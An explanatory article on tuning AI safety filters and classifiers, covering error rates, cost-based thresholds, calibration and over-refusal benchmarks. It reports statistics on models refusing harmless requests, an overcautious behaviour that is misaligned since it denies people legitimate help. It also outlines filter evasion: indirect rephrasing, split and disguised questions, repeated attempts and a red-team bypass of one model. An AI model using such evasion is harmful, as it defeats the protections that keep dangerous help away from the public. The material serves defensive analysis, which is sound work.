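# Reducing False Refusals in AI Safety Filters While Keeping Protection Against Serious Harm

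## How safety filters work and what recalibrating them means

A safety filter is any mechanism that stops an AI system from answering a request judged dangerous. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train the model itself to decline certain requests. They also run classifiers alongside it, which are smaller AI systems that read what the user sends, what the model writes, or both, and score how likely the text is to be harmful. Both kinds of filter also stop harmless requests, which is called a false refusal when the model declines and usually called overblocking when a separate filter stops the request. Recalibration is a deliberate change to a filter that aims to reduce either mistake while keeping the protection. Providers can confirm that these mistakes have fallen much more easily than they can confirm that the protection has held.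 Users complain about refusals and providers can count them in logs, but a dangerous request that gets past every filter looks like any other answered question in those logs.

The problem drew systematic attention in 2023, when *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced 250 plainly safe questions that resembled unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of them. The paper attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still found widespread refusals of harmless prompts across 29 newer models, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) described such refusals as frequent.

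### An easy pair and a hard case

A pair of requests from Röttger and colleagues shows the simple form of the problem. One is about how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running computer program, and the other is about how to "kill a person". Both use the same verb, but the rest of the sentence is enough to tell them apart, so a model that refuses the programmer is reacting to the word "kill" rather than to the request.

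Individual words did not explain all the refusals, even in that test. Llama 2 did worst on questions that explicitly named a safe setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, and fully refused 24 of 25. It mostly recognised the setting but refused anyway, on the grounds that it could not help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". This looks more like a rule learned too broadly than a misreading, and the two faults need different fixes.

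Some biological knowledge and work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Similarly, the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Dual-use requests are hard for safety filters to judge because a question about growing a virus can read the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning a weapon. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

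Zhang and colleagues attribute many false refusals to ambiguous requests, and they train models to answer the safe reading of a request while cautioning about the unsafe one. This works when the two readings call for different answers. It helps little in the virus case, because the vaccine maker and the weapon maker may want the same protocol, and a filter that has only the text must then allow both requests or block both.

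### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a biologist asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, how to get a better yield from a virus she is growing for a vaccine. Part of the filter is inside the model itself, because Anthropic trained it to decline some dangerous requests. To make trained refusals stricter or looser, a provider normally has to retrain the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a partial exception in GPT-6 Astra, which has a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for users flagged as potentially high risk.

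The classifiers run next, on every request. They check files, stored memory and web search results as well as the biologist's latest message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Text that she never typed can therefore trigger a block.

Running a powerful classifier over all traffic takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a more efficient arrangement, developed on earlier Claude models. A probe, which is a very small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes as it processes text, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. An earlier version of this cascade, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), sent about a tenth of traffic to the second stage. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges,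 its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block answers. A single component's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the whole system overblocks.

If the request passes, the classifier keeps checking as the model writes. It evaluates the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless alone but be harmful in context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that, in higher-risk uses, monitors the model's internal activity for signs that harmful content is coming. When it detects them, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, and a separate check reviews the content to determine whether the answer resumes or stops. OpenAI also runs all conversations through a fast classifier that flags biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics. Flagged content goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to classify the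 response against a list of threats and block high-risk ones.

If a classifier fires on the biologist's question, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, takes over from Fable 5, and she sees a notice saying so. This switch is called fallback. For requests about offensive hacking techniques, the substitute is the older Opus 4.8. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if the block comes partway through an answer, the partial text can stay and the weaker model can continue from there. Developers who connect their own software to the model get only a refusal unless they have set up fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright, with no fallback.

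Fallback makes a mistake less damaging, since the biologist gets a weaker answer instead of none. It protects only to the extent that the substitute model lacks the ability that made the request dangerous. Anthropic says it chose Opus 5 as the substitute in biology because that model lacks this ability.

The last layer works after the conversation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross set risk thresholds and may move them to stricter filtering, suspend them, or ask the user to apply for trusted access. This programme gives verified users a less restricted version of a model.

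Anthropic calls the stacking of imperfect layers "defense in depth". Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and stop 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. A harmful request must get past both layers, so the miss rates multiply and only 1% succeed. A harmless request fails if either layer stops it, so the false-alarm rates roughly add, to about 2%. But if both layers miss the same harmful requests, the second adds no protection. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" them. Testing one loosened layer alone therefore can't show how well the whole system still protects against harm.

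### The two error rates

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through. To measure either, someone has to decide beforehand which requests are harmful, so the clearest figures come from test sets.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran such a test on two OpenAI models with their filters on, counting evasive answers as refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. The miss rate therefore fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the false-positive rate rose nearly fivefold, from 1% to 4.7%.

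Live traffic isn't labeled as harmful or harmless, so providers can only measure the production refusal rate, the share of real traffic that a filter blocks. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on real traffic, while Cunningham and colleagues give the same number as the share of all production traffic that the system flagged. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all traffic is harmless. That assumption is reasonable for weapons chemistry on a general chatbot, but weaker for a service popular with hackers, authorized or not.

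An average over all traffic also doesn't show which kinds of requests are blocked. If one request in a thousand concerned virology, a filter that blocked half of those and nothing else would have a production refusal rate of 0.05%, but virologists would find the product close to useless. Refusal rates also depend on the unit counted. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5%, is a share of sessions, and one session can hold many requests. None of these figures measures how many harmful requests the filter misses.

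Some false positives are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a system to produce what its filters should have stopped. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour may be one that was unlikely to do harm anyway. A provider that narrows the margin loses some of this protection, even if the filter still catches every harmful request in an ordinary test.

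### Three changes with one name

Providers use similar language for three quite different alterations, and each does something different to the two error rates.

The simplest way to recalibrate a filter is to move its threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. Cunningham and colleagues first chose an acceptable refusal rate, 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. They set the threshold to produce that rate, then measured how well the system withstood attack. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so a provider that reduces false positives this way alone accepts some extra risk. That risk may be tiny if very few harmful requests score between the old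 and new thresholds, but someone has to check.

A provider can instead reduce both false refusals and misses by making the filter better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, through better training data, a stronger classifier or more context. Between Anthropic's two generations of classifiers, refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and attackers hired to break the newer system found serious weaknesses less often, though the attack result depends on who attacked and for how long. A provider can also hold the refusal rate steady and use the whole improvement to reduce misses.

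A model can get better on average at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, yet in one field become safer while refusing more legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor both in handling harmful requests safely and in answering legitimate ones. In OpenAI's separate evaluation of the model's own biology refusals, safe handling of the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, but the share of benign requests that the model did not over-refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

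The remaining change is to rewrite the rule about what counts as harmful. For Anthropic's classifiers, the rule is a written document called the classifier constitution, which the company uses to generate training data. Rewriting it changes what both error rates measure, because it changes which requests count as harmful. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 biology requests, 100 are harmful under the old rule. The filter misses 10 of those and blocks 45 of the other 900, so its miss rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Then a new rule makes 40 of the 100 acceptable. The retrained filter allows all 40, misses 6 of the remaining 60, and blocks 47 of the 940 that now count as harmless. Both rates are unchanged, but the filter now allows 46 of the 100 requests that were harmful under the old rule, up from 10.

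Whether that is a loss of protection depends on whether the old rule was right about the 40 requests. An error rate can't be used to decide this, because it requires judging what the answers would let someone do. The practical remedy for measurement is to score the old and new filters on the same requests under both rules.

Real recalibrations often combine these changes. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution for Fable 5 to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks and attributed the drop partly to the classifier getting better at subtle distinctions. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of the better classifier. Anthropic also wrote that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on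 harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate.

### Who pays, and why providers accept it

Overblocking affects people whose ordinary requests sound dangerous. Patients who wanted help with laboratory results or symptoms triggered Fable 5's original biology filter, as did clinicians and students. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade soon after the launch. The August revision kept virology, toxicology and molecular design behind the filter, so professional biologists remained largely shut out.

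Defenders of computer systems have a similar complaint, because finding a flaw to repair it starts much like finding one to exploit it. *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), the Ukrainian site InternetUA's account of a TechCrunch report, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team as saying that Fable refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, of the start-up Tolmo, found that just asking for secure code could get a user moved to the older model. To make coordinated attacks on its filters harder, Anthropic also charges users for certain requests that its biology classifiers block before any answer appears.

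Anthropic says it expected the frustration. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help beyond what other available tools already provide, and it judged that in biology the result could be catastrophic. It also had a commercial and practical reason to use a crude, broad filter, which let it release the model for everything else immediately instead of waiting weeks or months for a precise one. Despite his complaints, Suiche thought it was right to start with the strictest limits and loosen them over time, because starting with limits that are too loose lets attackers' requests through.

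## What decision theory says about where to set a filter

Whether a provider should start with strict limits and loosen them later, as Suiche thought, depends on how serious it considers blocking a harmless request compared with missing a dangerous one. Statisticians and engineers developed a theory of such choices for medical tests, fraud detection and speech recognition, and most of it applies to safety filters. To use it, a provider needs to know how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It can only estimate both, so the theory is more useful for revealing the assumptions behind a recalibration than for calculating the right threshold.

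### The error curve

A classifier scores every request, and each possible threshold gives a false-positive rate and a miss rate. Plotting these two rates for every threshold gives a curve that runs from blocking nothing, which misses every harmful request, to blocking everything, which misses none. Martin, Doddington and colleagues introduced a version with an error rate on each axis in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, for systems that recognise speakers and languages. They argued that a single number can't describe a detector that trades one error against the other. The older and more common ROC curve plots the catch rate (100% minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate.

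Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve. A better classifier has a better curve, with fewer misses at the same false-positive rate. To show that a classifier is better, a tester can fix one error rate and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues did this by holding two competing systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat. Without such a control, the results can be ambiguous. For example, SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor could mean that OpenAI built a better filter and set it strictly, or that it only moved the threshold along the old curve.

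Redefining what counts as harmful also changes the curve, even if the classifier gets no better at telling requests apart. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them.

The curves of two classifiers can cross, so that neither is better at every false-positive rate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a safety classifier and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning first. Reasoning made it more accurate overall. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught only 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning, against 40.0% without. Reasoning had pushed its scores towards the extremes even when the verdict was wrong. The classifier initially gave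 one safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as the reasoning went on, and a strict threshold cannot separate mistakes like that from correct verdicts.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning classifier with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so changing the threshold barely changes what it blocks. A provider that chooses a classifier by average accuracy may therefore pick one that performs worse at the low false-positive rates the provider will use.

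### The cost rule

The curve shows which pairs of error rates are available, and the costs determine which pair to choose. Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing the request is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

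(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) gives the inequality, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the cut-off in a more general form that also allows for losses from correct decisions. The cut-off here depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block. If both mistakes are equally bad, the filter should block whatever is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, and the filter should block a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

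Banks reason in the same way. In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit-card transaction even when it is most likely legitimate. Anthropic followed the same logic when it at first blocked nearly all biology requests, but it did not quantify the harm from wrongly refusing a request or from wrongly allowing one.

### What belongs in the two costs

Falling back to a substitute model lowers C_FP. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Suppose a harmless user loses 1 unit from an outright refusal and 0.2 units from a fallback, and a miss does 10,000 units of harm. The cut-off then drops from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50,000, so a useful fallback justifies more blocking. But the benefit varies between users. A virologist whose question is beyond the substitute model loses nearly as much as she would from a refusal.

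C_FN should count only the harm that the answer adds. If the substitute model gives an attacker half as much help as the main one, a block withholds only the other half. If a search engine would supply the same information, a block prevents very little harm.

Elkan's formal reason for this is that all the costs in a decision must be measured from the same baseline. He uses a well-known German loan dataset to show how easily people get this wrong. Its cost table assigns 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. For a safety filter, a sensible baseline is what the user could do without the model. This applies to harmless users too, so C_FP is also small when a competitor's model would answer the question equally well.

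A case from June 2026 shows how much the baseline matters. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's filters and obtained, among other things, code that demonstrated how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. By a strict count, this miss therefore added almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the technique and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. The cost rule hardly supports that trade if C_FN means harm to the public. The trade makes more sense if C_FN includes harm to the company, because the US government had put export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon report.

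The same reasoning applies inside a system with several layers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) points out that a classifier adds nothing by catching a request the model would have refused anyway. On indirectly worded harmful requests, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the target model refused and only 4% of those it answered. A catch rate over all harmful requests therefore overstates the harm the classifier prevents.

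Few filter designers assign explicit values to C_FN and C_FP, but some use rough substitutes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests on properties including offensive risk, defensive benefit and how often legitimate users are expected to make them. These three correspond loosely to C_FN, C_FP and the probability that a request is harmless. The framework leaves the weighting, which is usually what people disagree about, to each provider's policy.

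### Rare harm and many false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick.

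Axelsson then applied the point to software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He assumed 100,000 logged events a day, two of them real intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the system raises about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of its alarms are real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system much more than the detection rate does.

The calculation for an AI filter is similar. Assume that 100 of every million requests are harmful and that the filter catches 95% of them. Both numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the figure for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, the filter wrongly blocks about 3,800 requests and correctly blocks 95, so 2.4% of its blocks are correct. At the second generation's 0.05%, it wrongly blocks about 500, and the correct share rises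 to 16%. The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate:

| Harmful requests per million (assumed) | Correct blocks, if the filter catches 95% | Share of blocks that are correct, at 0.38% false positives | Share of blocks that are correct, at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 20% | 66% |

In Axelsson's setting, a low share of real alarms was damaging because a person had to investigate each one and would soon stop taking them seriously. A safety filter blocks automatically, and false alarms don't make it less likely to act, so a low share of correct blocks doesn't prove that the filter is too strict. At 0.38%, the filter makes 40 wrong blocks for each correct one, but those 40 do far less harm than one miss if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block.

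A small rise in misses can outweigh a large cut in wrong blocks. Suppose a wrong block counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 10,000, again assuming 100 harmful requests per million. With 3,800 wrong blocks and 5 misses, the total loss is 53,800 units. Cutting the wrong blocks to 500 reduces it by 3,300, to 50,500. But if the recalibrated filter also catches 94 harmful requests instead of 95, the total rises to 60,500. The total loss is unchanged if the catch rate falls from 95% to about 94.7%, a drop that would be hard to detect even in a large test.

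Provost and Fawcett's formula for expected cost explains why the margin is so thin. It weights each error rate by how common that type of request is and how bad the error is. In this example, harmful requests are about 10,000 times rarer than harmless ones and 10,000 times worse to get wrong, so the two factors cancel, and one percentage point on the miss rate matters as much as one point on the false-positive rate. In SecureBio's results, GPT-6 Astra's miss rate was 16.7 points lower than its predecessor's, and its false-positive rate was 3.7 points higher. If those results carried over to live traffic, its stricter behaviour reduced expected cost on these assumptions.

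Another response to rare harm, from network security, is to avoid acting on a single alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. Reviews of suspicious accounts can work similarly. But a filter meant to stop a single catastrophic answer can't wait for more alarms, because by then the user has the answer.

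### Long sessions

A small error rate per request adds up over a long session. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and a user makes 50, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. For an AI agent making 500 requests in a task, it is about 39%. An interruption can also do more harm in a long task than in a chat because it may spoil work already done, so C_FP may need to be higher for agents.

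These figures assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are. Someone who works on vaccines all day will set off a biology filter repeatedly, while most other people never will. At the same average rate per request, this clustering means that fewer sessions contain a wrong block, but the affected sessions contain many. A share of sessions, such as Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, therefore doesn't show how much experiences differ between groups of users.

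### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

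*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for nine classifiers on 12 public test sets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for classifiers reading users' prompts and 11.4% for those reading models' answers. Several classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Jailbreaks made calibration worse, but the usual accuracy measures didn't show it. On a set of attack prompts, the classifier WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a common measure that combines catches and false alarms, while its calibration error was 34.9%.

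Temperature scaling can easily correct some of a classifier's overconfidence by dividing its raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, it reduced the average error in the probabilities from 4.3% to 1.5% for a classifier trained to give only a label. That is very good by ordinary standards, but it is little evidence of whether scores near a cut-off of 0.0001, or 0.01%, are accurate. To check, experts would have to judge tens of thousands of requests with scores near the cut-off and might find only a handful of harmful ones. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve the error curve.

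Developers often train and test classifiers on data in which harmful examples are far more common than in real use, and this distorts the probabilities too. Elkan derives a correction that is simplest to state in odds. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the classifier gives a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, and the true probability is roughly 0.0009. That is still nine times the cut-off of 0.0001, so the filter should block the request. A true probability of 0.0001 corresponds to a score of about 0.5 on this classifier. Setting the threshold at 0.5 therefore means treating a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, even though 0.5 may look neutral. The correction holds only if the harmful requests in real use resemble those in the training data.

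Many developers set a filter's threshold without using probabilities. They decide how many false positives they can tolerate and catch as much as possible within that limit, an approach called the Neyman–Pearson criterion. It requires only a good sample of harmless requests, which are plentiful. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested a version on emails, using fresh legitimate examples to set the threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the catch rate fell by 6.3 percentage points. The paper advises developers to reject a classifier if meeting the false-positive target makes it miss too much. Choosing a limit still involves judging how harmful a false positive is relative to a miss, because every limit implies some ratio between the two, even if nobody has calculated it.

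A threshold set this way can also become outdated when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model whose internal activity the probes read. In the first phase of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, barely changed in any comparison, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the changes in the false-positive rate.

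Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target. But when the researchers replaced 1% of the stored prompts with harmful ones that scored highly, the reset probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Even with clean data, harmless prompts alone can't show how the miss rate has changed.

### When the costs are unknown

Provost and Fawcett observed that costs and base rates are seldom known precisely, even in fraud detection, where companies can count their losses. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks to estimate C_FN from. If reasonable estimates of the cost ratio range from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the cut-off ranges from about 0.1% to 0.0001%. In the earlier example, avoiding 3,300 wrong blocks would offset about three extra misses per million requests at the lower ratio, but less than a hundredth of a miss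 at the higher one.

Even without knowing the costs, a provider can prefer a new classifier if its curve is better than the old one's at every threshold. Provost and Fawcett generalise this by plotting all the available classifiers together and discarding any that could not be the best choice under any combination of costs and base rates. This can justify replacing a classifier, but it doesn't settle how much of the improvement to use for reducing wrong blocks and how much for reducing misses.

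A single C_FN is also a simplification. In Elkan's credit-card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent transaction is the size of that transaction, so it varies. The harm from a missed request varies much more, from nothing to a catastrophe. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and other fields, and to be cautious about any average across them.

### Attackers who respond to the boundary

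The cost rule treats the probability of harm as a fixed property of a request. That is reasonable for diseases, which don't change to evade a test, but people who want dangerous answers look for whatever the filter now lets through. Suppose a provider finds that a certain type of question makes up 100,000 of its million requests and that only 5 of those are harmful. The probability of harm is 0.00005, below the cut-off of 0.0001, so the provider stops blocking that type. If 50 would-be attackers then learn to phrase their requests this way because the filter allows it, the probability rises to about 0.00055. That is more than five times the cut-off, so a decision that was correct on past data is now wrong.

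Attackers may not need much skill to get past a filter. Karne had 647 harmful requests rewritten at three levels of directness while keeping the intent the same. Gemma 4 answered 12 of them at least once when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. Llama Guard 3, at a fixed threshold, missed 6% of the blunt versions and 85% of the indirect ones. Stricter thresholds helped only partly. When the text classifiers in the study flagged 10% of harmless prompts, they still let through more than a third of the requests that Gemma 4 had refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one.

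Repetition also helps attackers. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider can suspend an account long before the fiftieth, but a determined person's chance of success can still be higher than the filter's miss rate per request.

There are reasons to think a provider can sometimes loosen a filter despite this objection. Attackers have to find the opening, and the content just inside a wide safety margin may be of little use to them. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up a question and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A miss of this kind does less harm than C_FN would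 suggest. The difference between the two attacks also worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers can search for a method that reduces accuracy less.

The objection therefore matters most when attackers are patient and well funded and the harm is extreme, as with state weapons programmes. It matters much less when the blocked material is widely available. In the first case, a provider has to estimate the filter's miss rate after attackers have studied the new boundary. It can't rely on the miss rate for last month's harmful requests, and ordinary test sets don't contain the requests those attackers will write.

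## What benchmarks of false refusal measure

Ordinary prompts rarely cause false refusals, so researchers write harmless prompts that look dangerous and count how many a model refuses. The better tests also include harmful prompts, which the model should refuse. These benchmarks are useful for exposing particular faults and comparing two versions of a model on the same questions. They are a poor measure of how often users meet a refusal, and their harmful prompts are too few and too openly harmful to show that a recalibrated filter still stops a determined attacker.

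### Matched pairs

Later benchmarks followed the pattern of XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues. They wrote 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. They then wrote 200 clearly unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Two annotators graded each answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which the model both refuses and helps. The annotators agreed at least 93.8% of the time for every model.

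The harmful questions matter because a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on the harmless ones. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, came close to doing this:

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmful questions fully refused | Harmful questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 38% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14% | 97.5% | 0% |
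| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 23.5% | 64% |
| Hypothetical model that refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Judged by the first column alone, Mistral 7B without instructions is the best real model in the table, but it also gave detailed instructions for violent assault. Reporting only the results for harmful prompts is misleading too, because it hides false refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cut successful jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B to 4.42% but left the model refusing 81.75% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

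A test that includes both harmless and harmful questions can still miss a loss of protection. A model that failed to refuse 1.5% of questions like XSTest's harmful ones would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 200. The earlier example depended on a fall of only 0.3 percentage points in the catch rate, which a test of this size can't detect. Röttger and colleagues offer the harmful questions as a check on the harmless ones, not as a full safety test.

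### Larger tests written by models

By 2024 the strongest models answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated its prompts automatically instead of having people write them. The open model Mixtral produced 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five milder prompts. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This left 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful prompts and a "hard" set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

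Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Across successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals on the hard set fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, while the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 5.3% to 37.9%. Measuring only false refusals would have missed that loss of protection. But a model can refuse far fewer harmless prompts without answering many more harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8% of the hard set, compared with 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus, and answered only slightly more harmful prompts (3.0% compared with 1.9%).

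Zhang and colleagues designed FalseReject to have harder and more varied prompts. One model wrote prompts meant to look as alarming as possible while staying harmless. A second model judged whether they were unsafe, and the first revised them in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final automated check found it harmless. Three people then reviewed each candidate for the test set, which has about 1,100 prompts in 44 categories.

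Of the 29 models compared, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Size didn't predict compliance, since the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) complied with 78.4% of prompts and the largest (405 billion) with 56.3%. The comparison used only harmless prompts, so DeepSeek-R1's high score could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to refuse. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of serious safety weaknesses in open reasoning models.

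### Results for 2026 models

In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models on 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks. An answer counted as a refusal only if two grading models from other companies agreed. HarmBench, in the last column below, is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench hard set, harmless | FalseReject, harmless | HarmBench, harmful |
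|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

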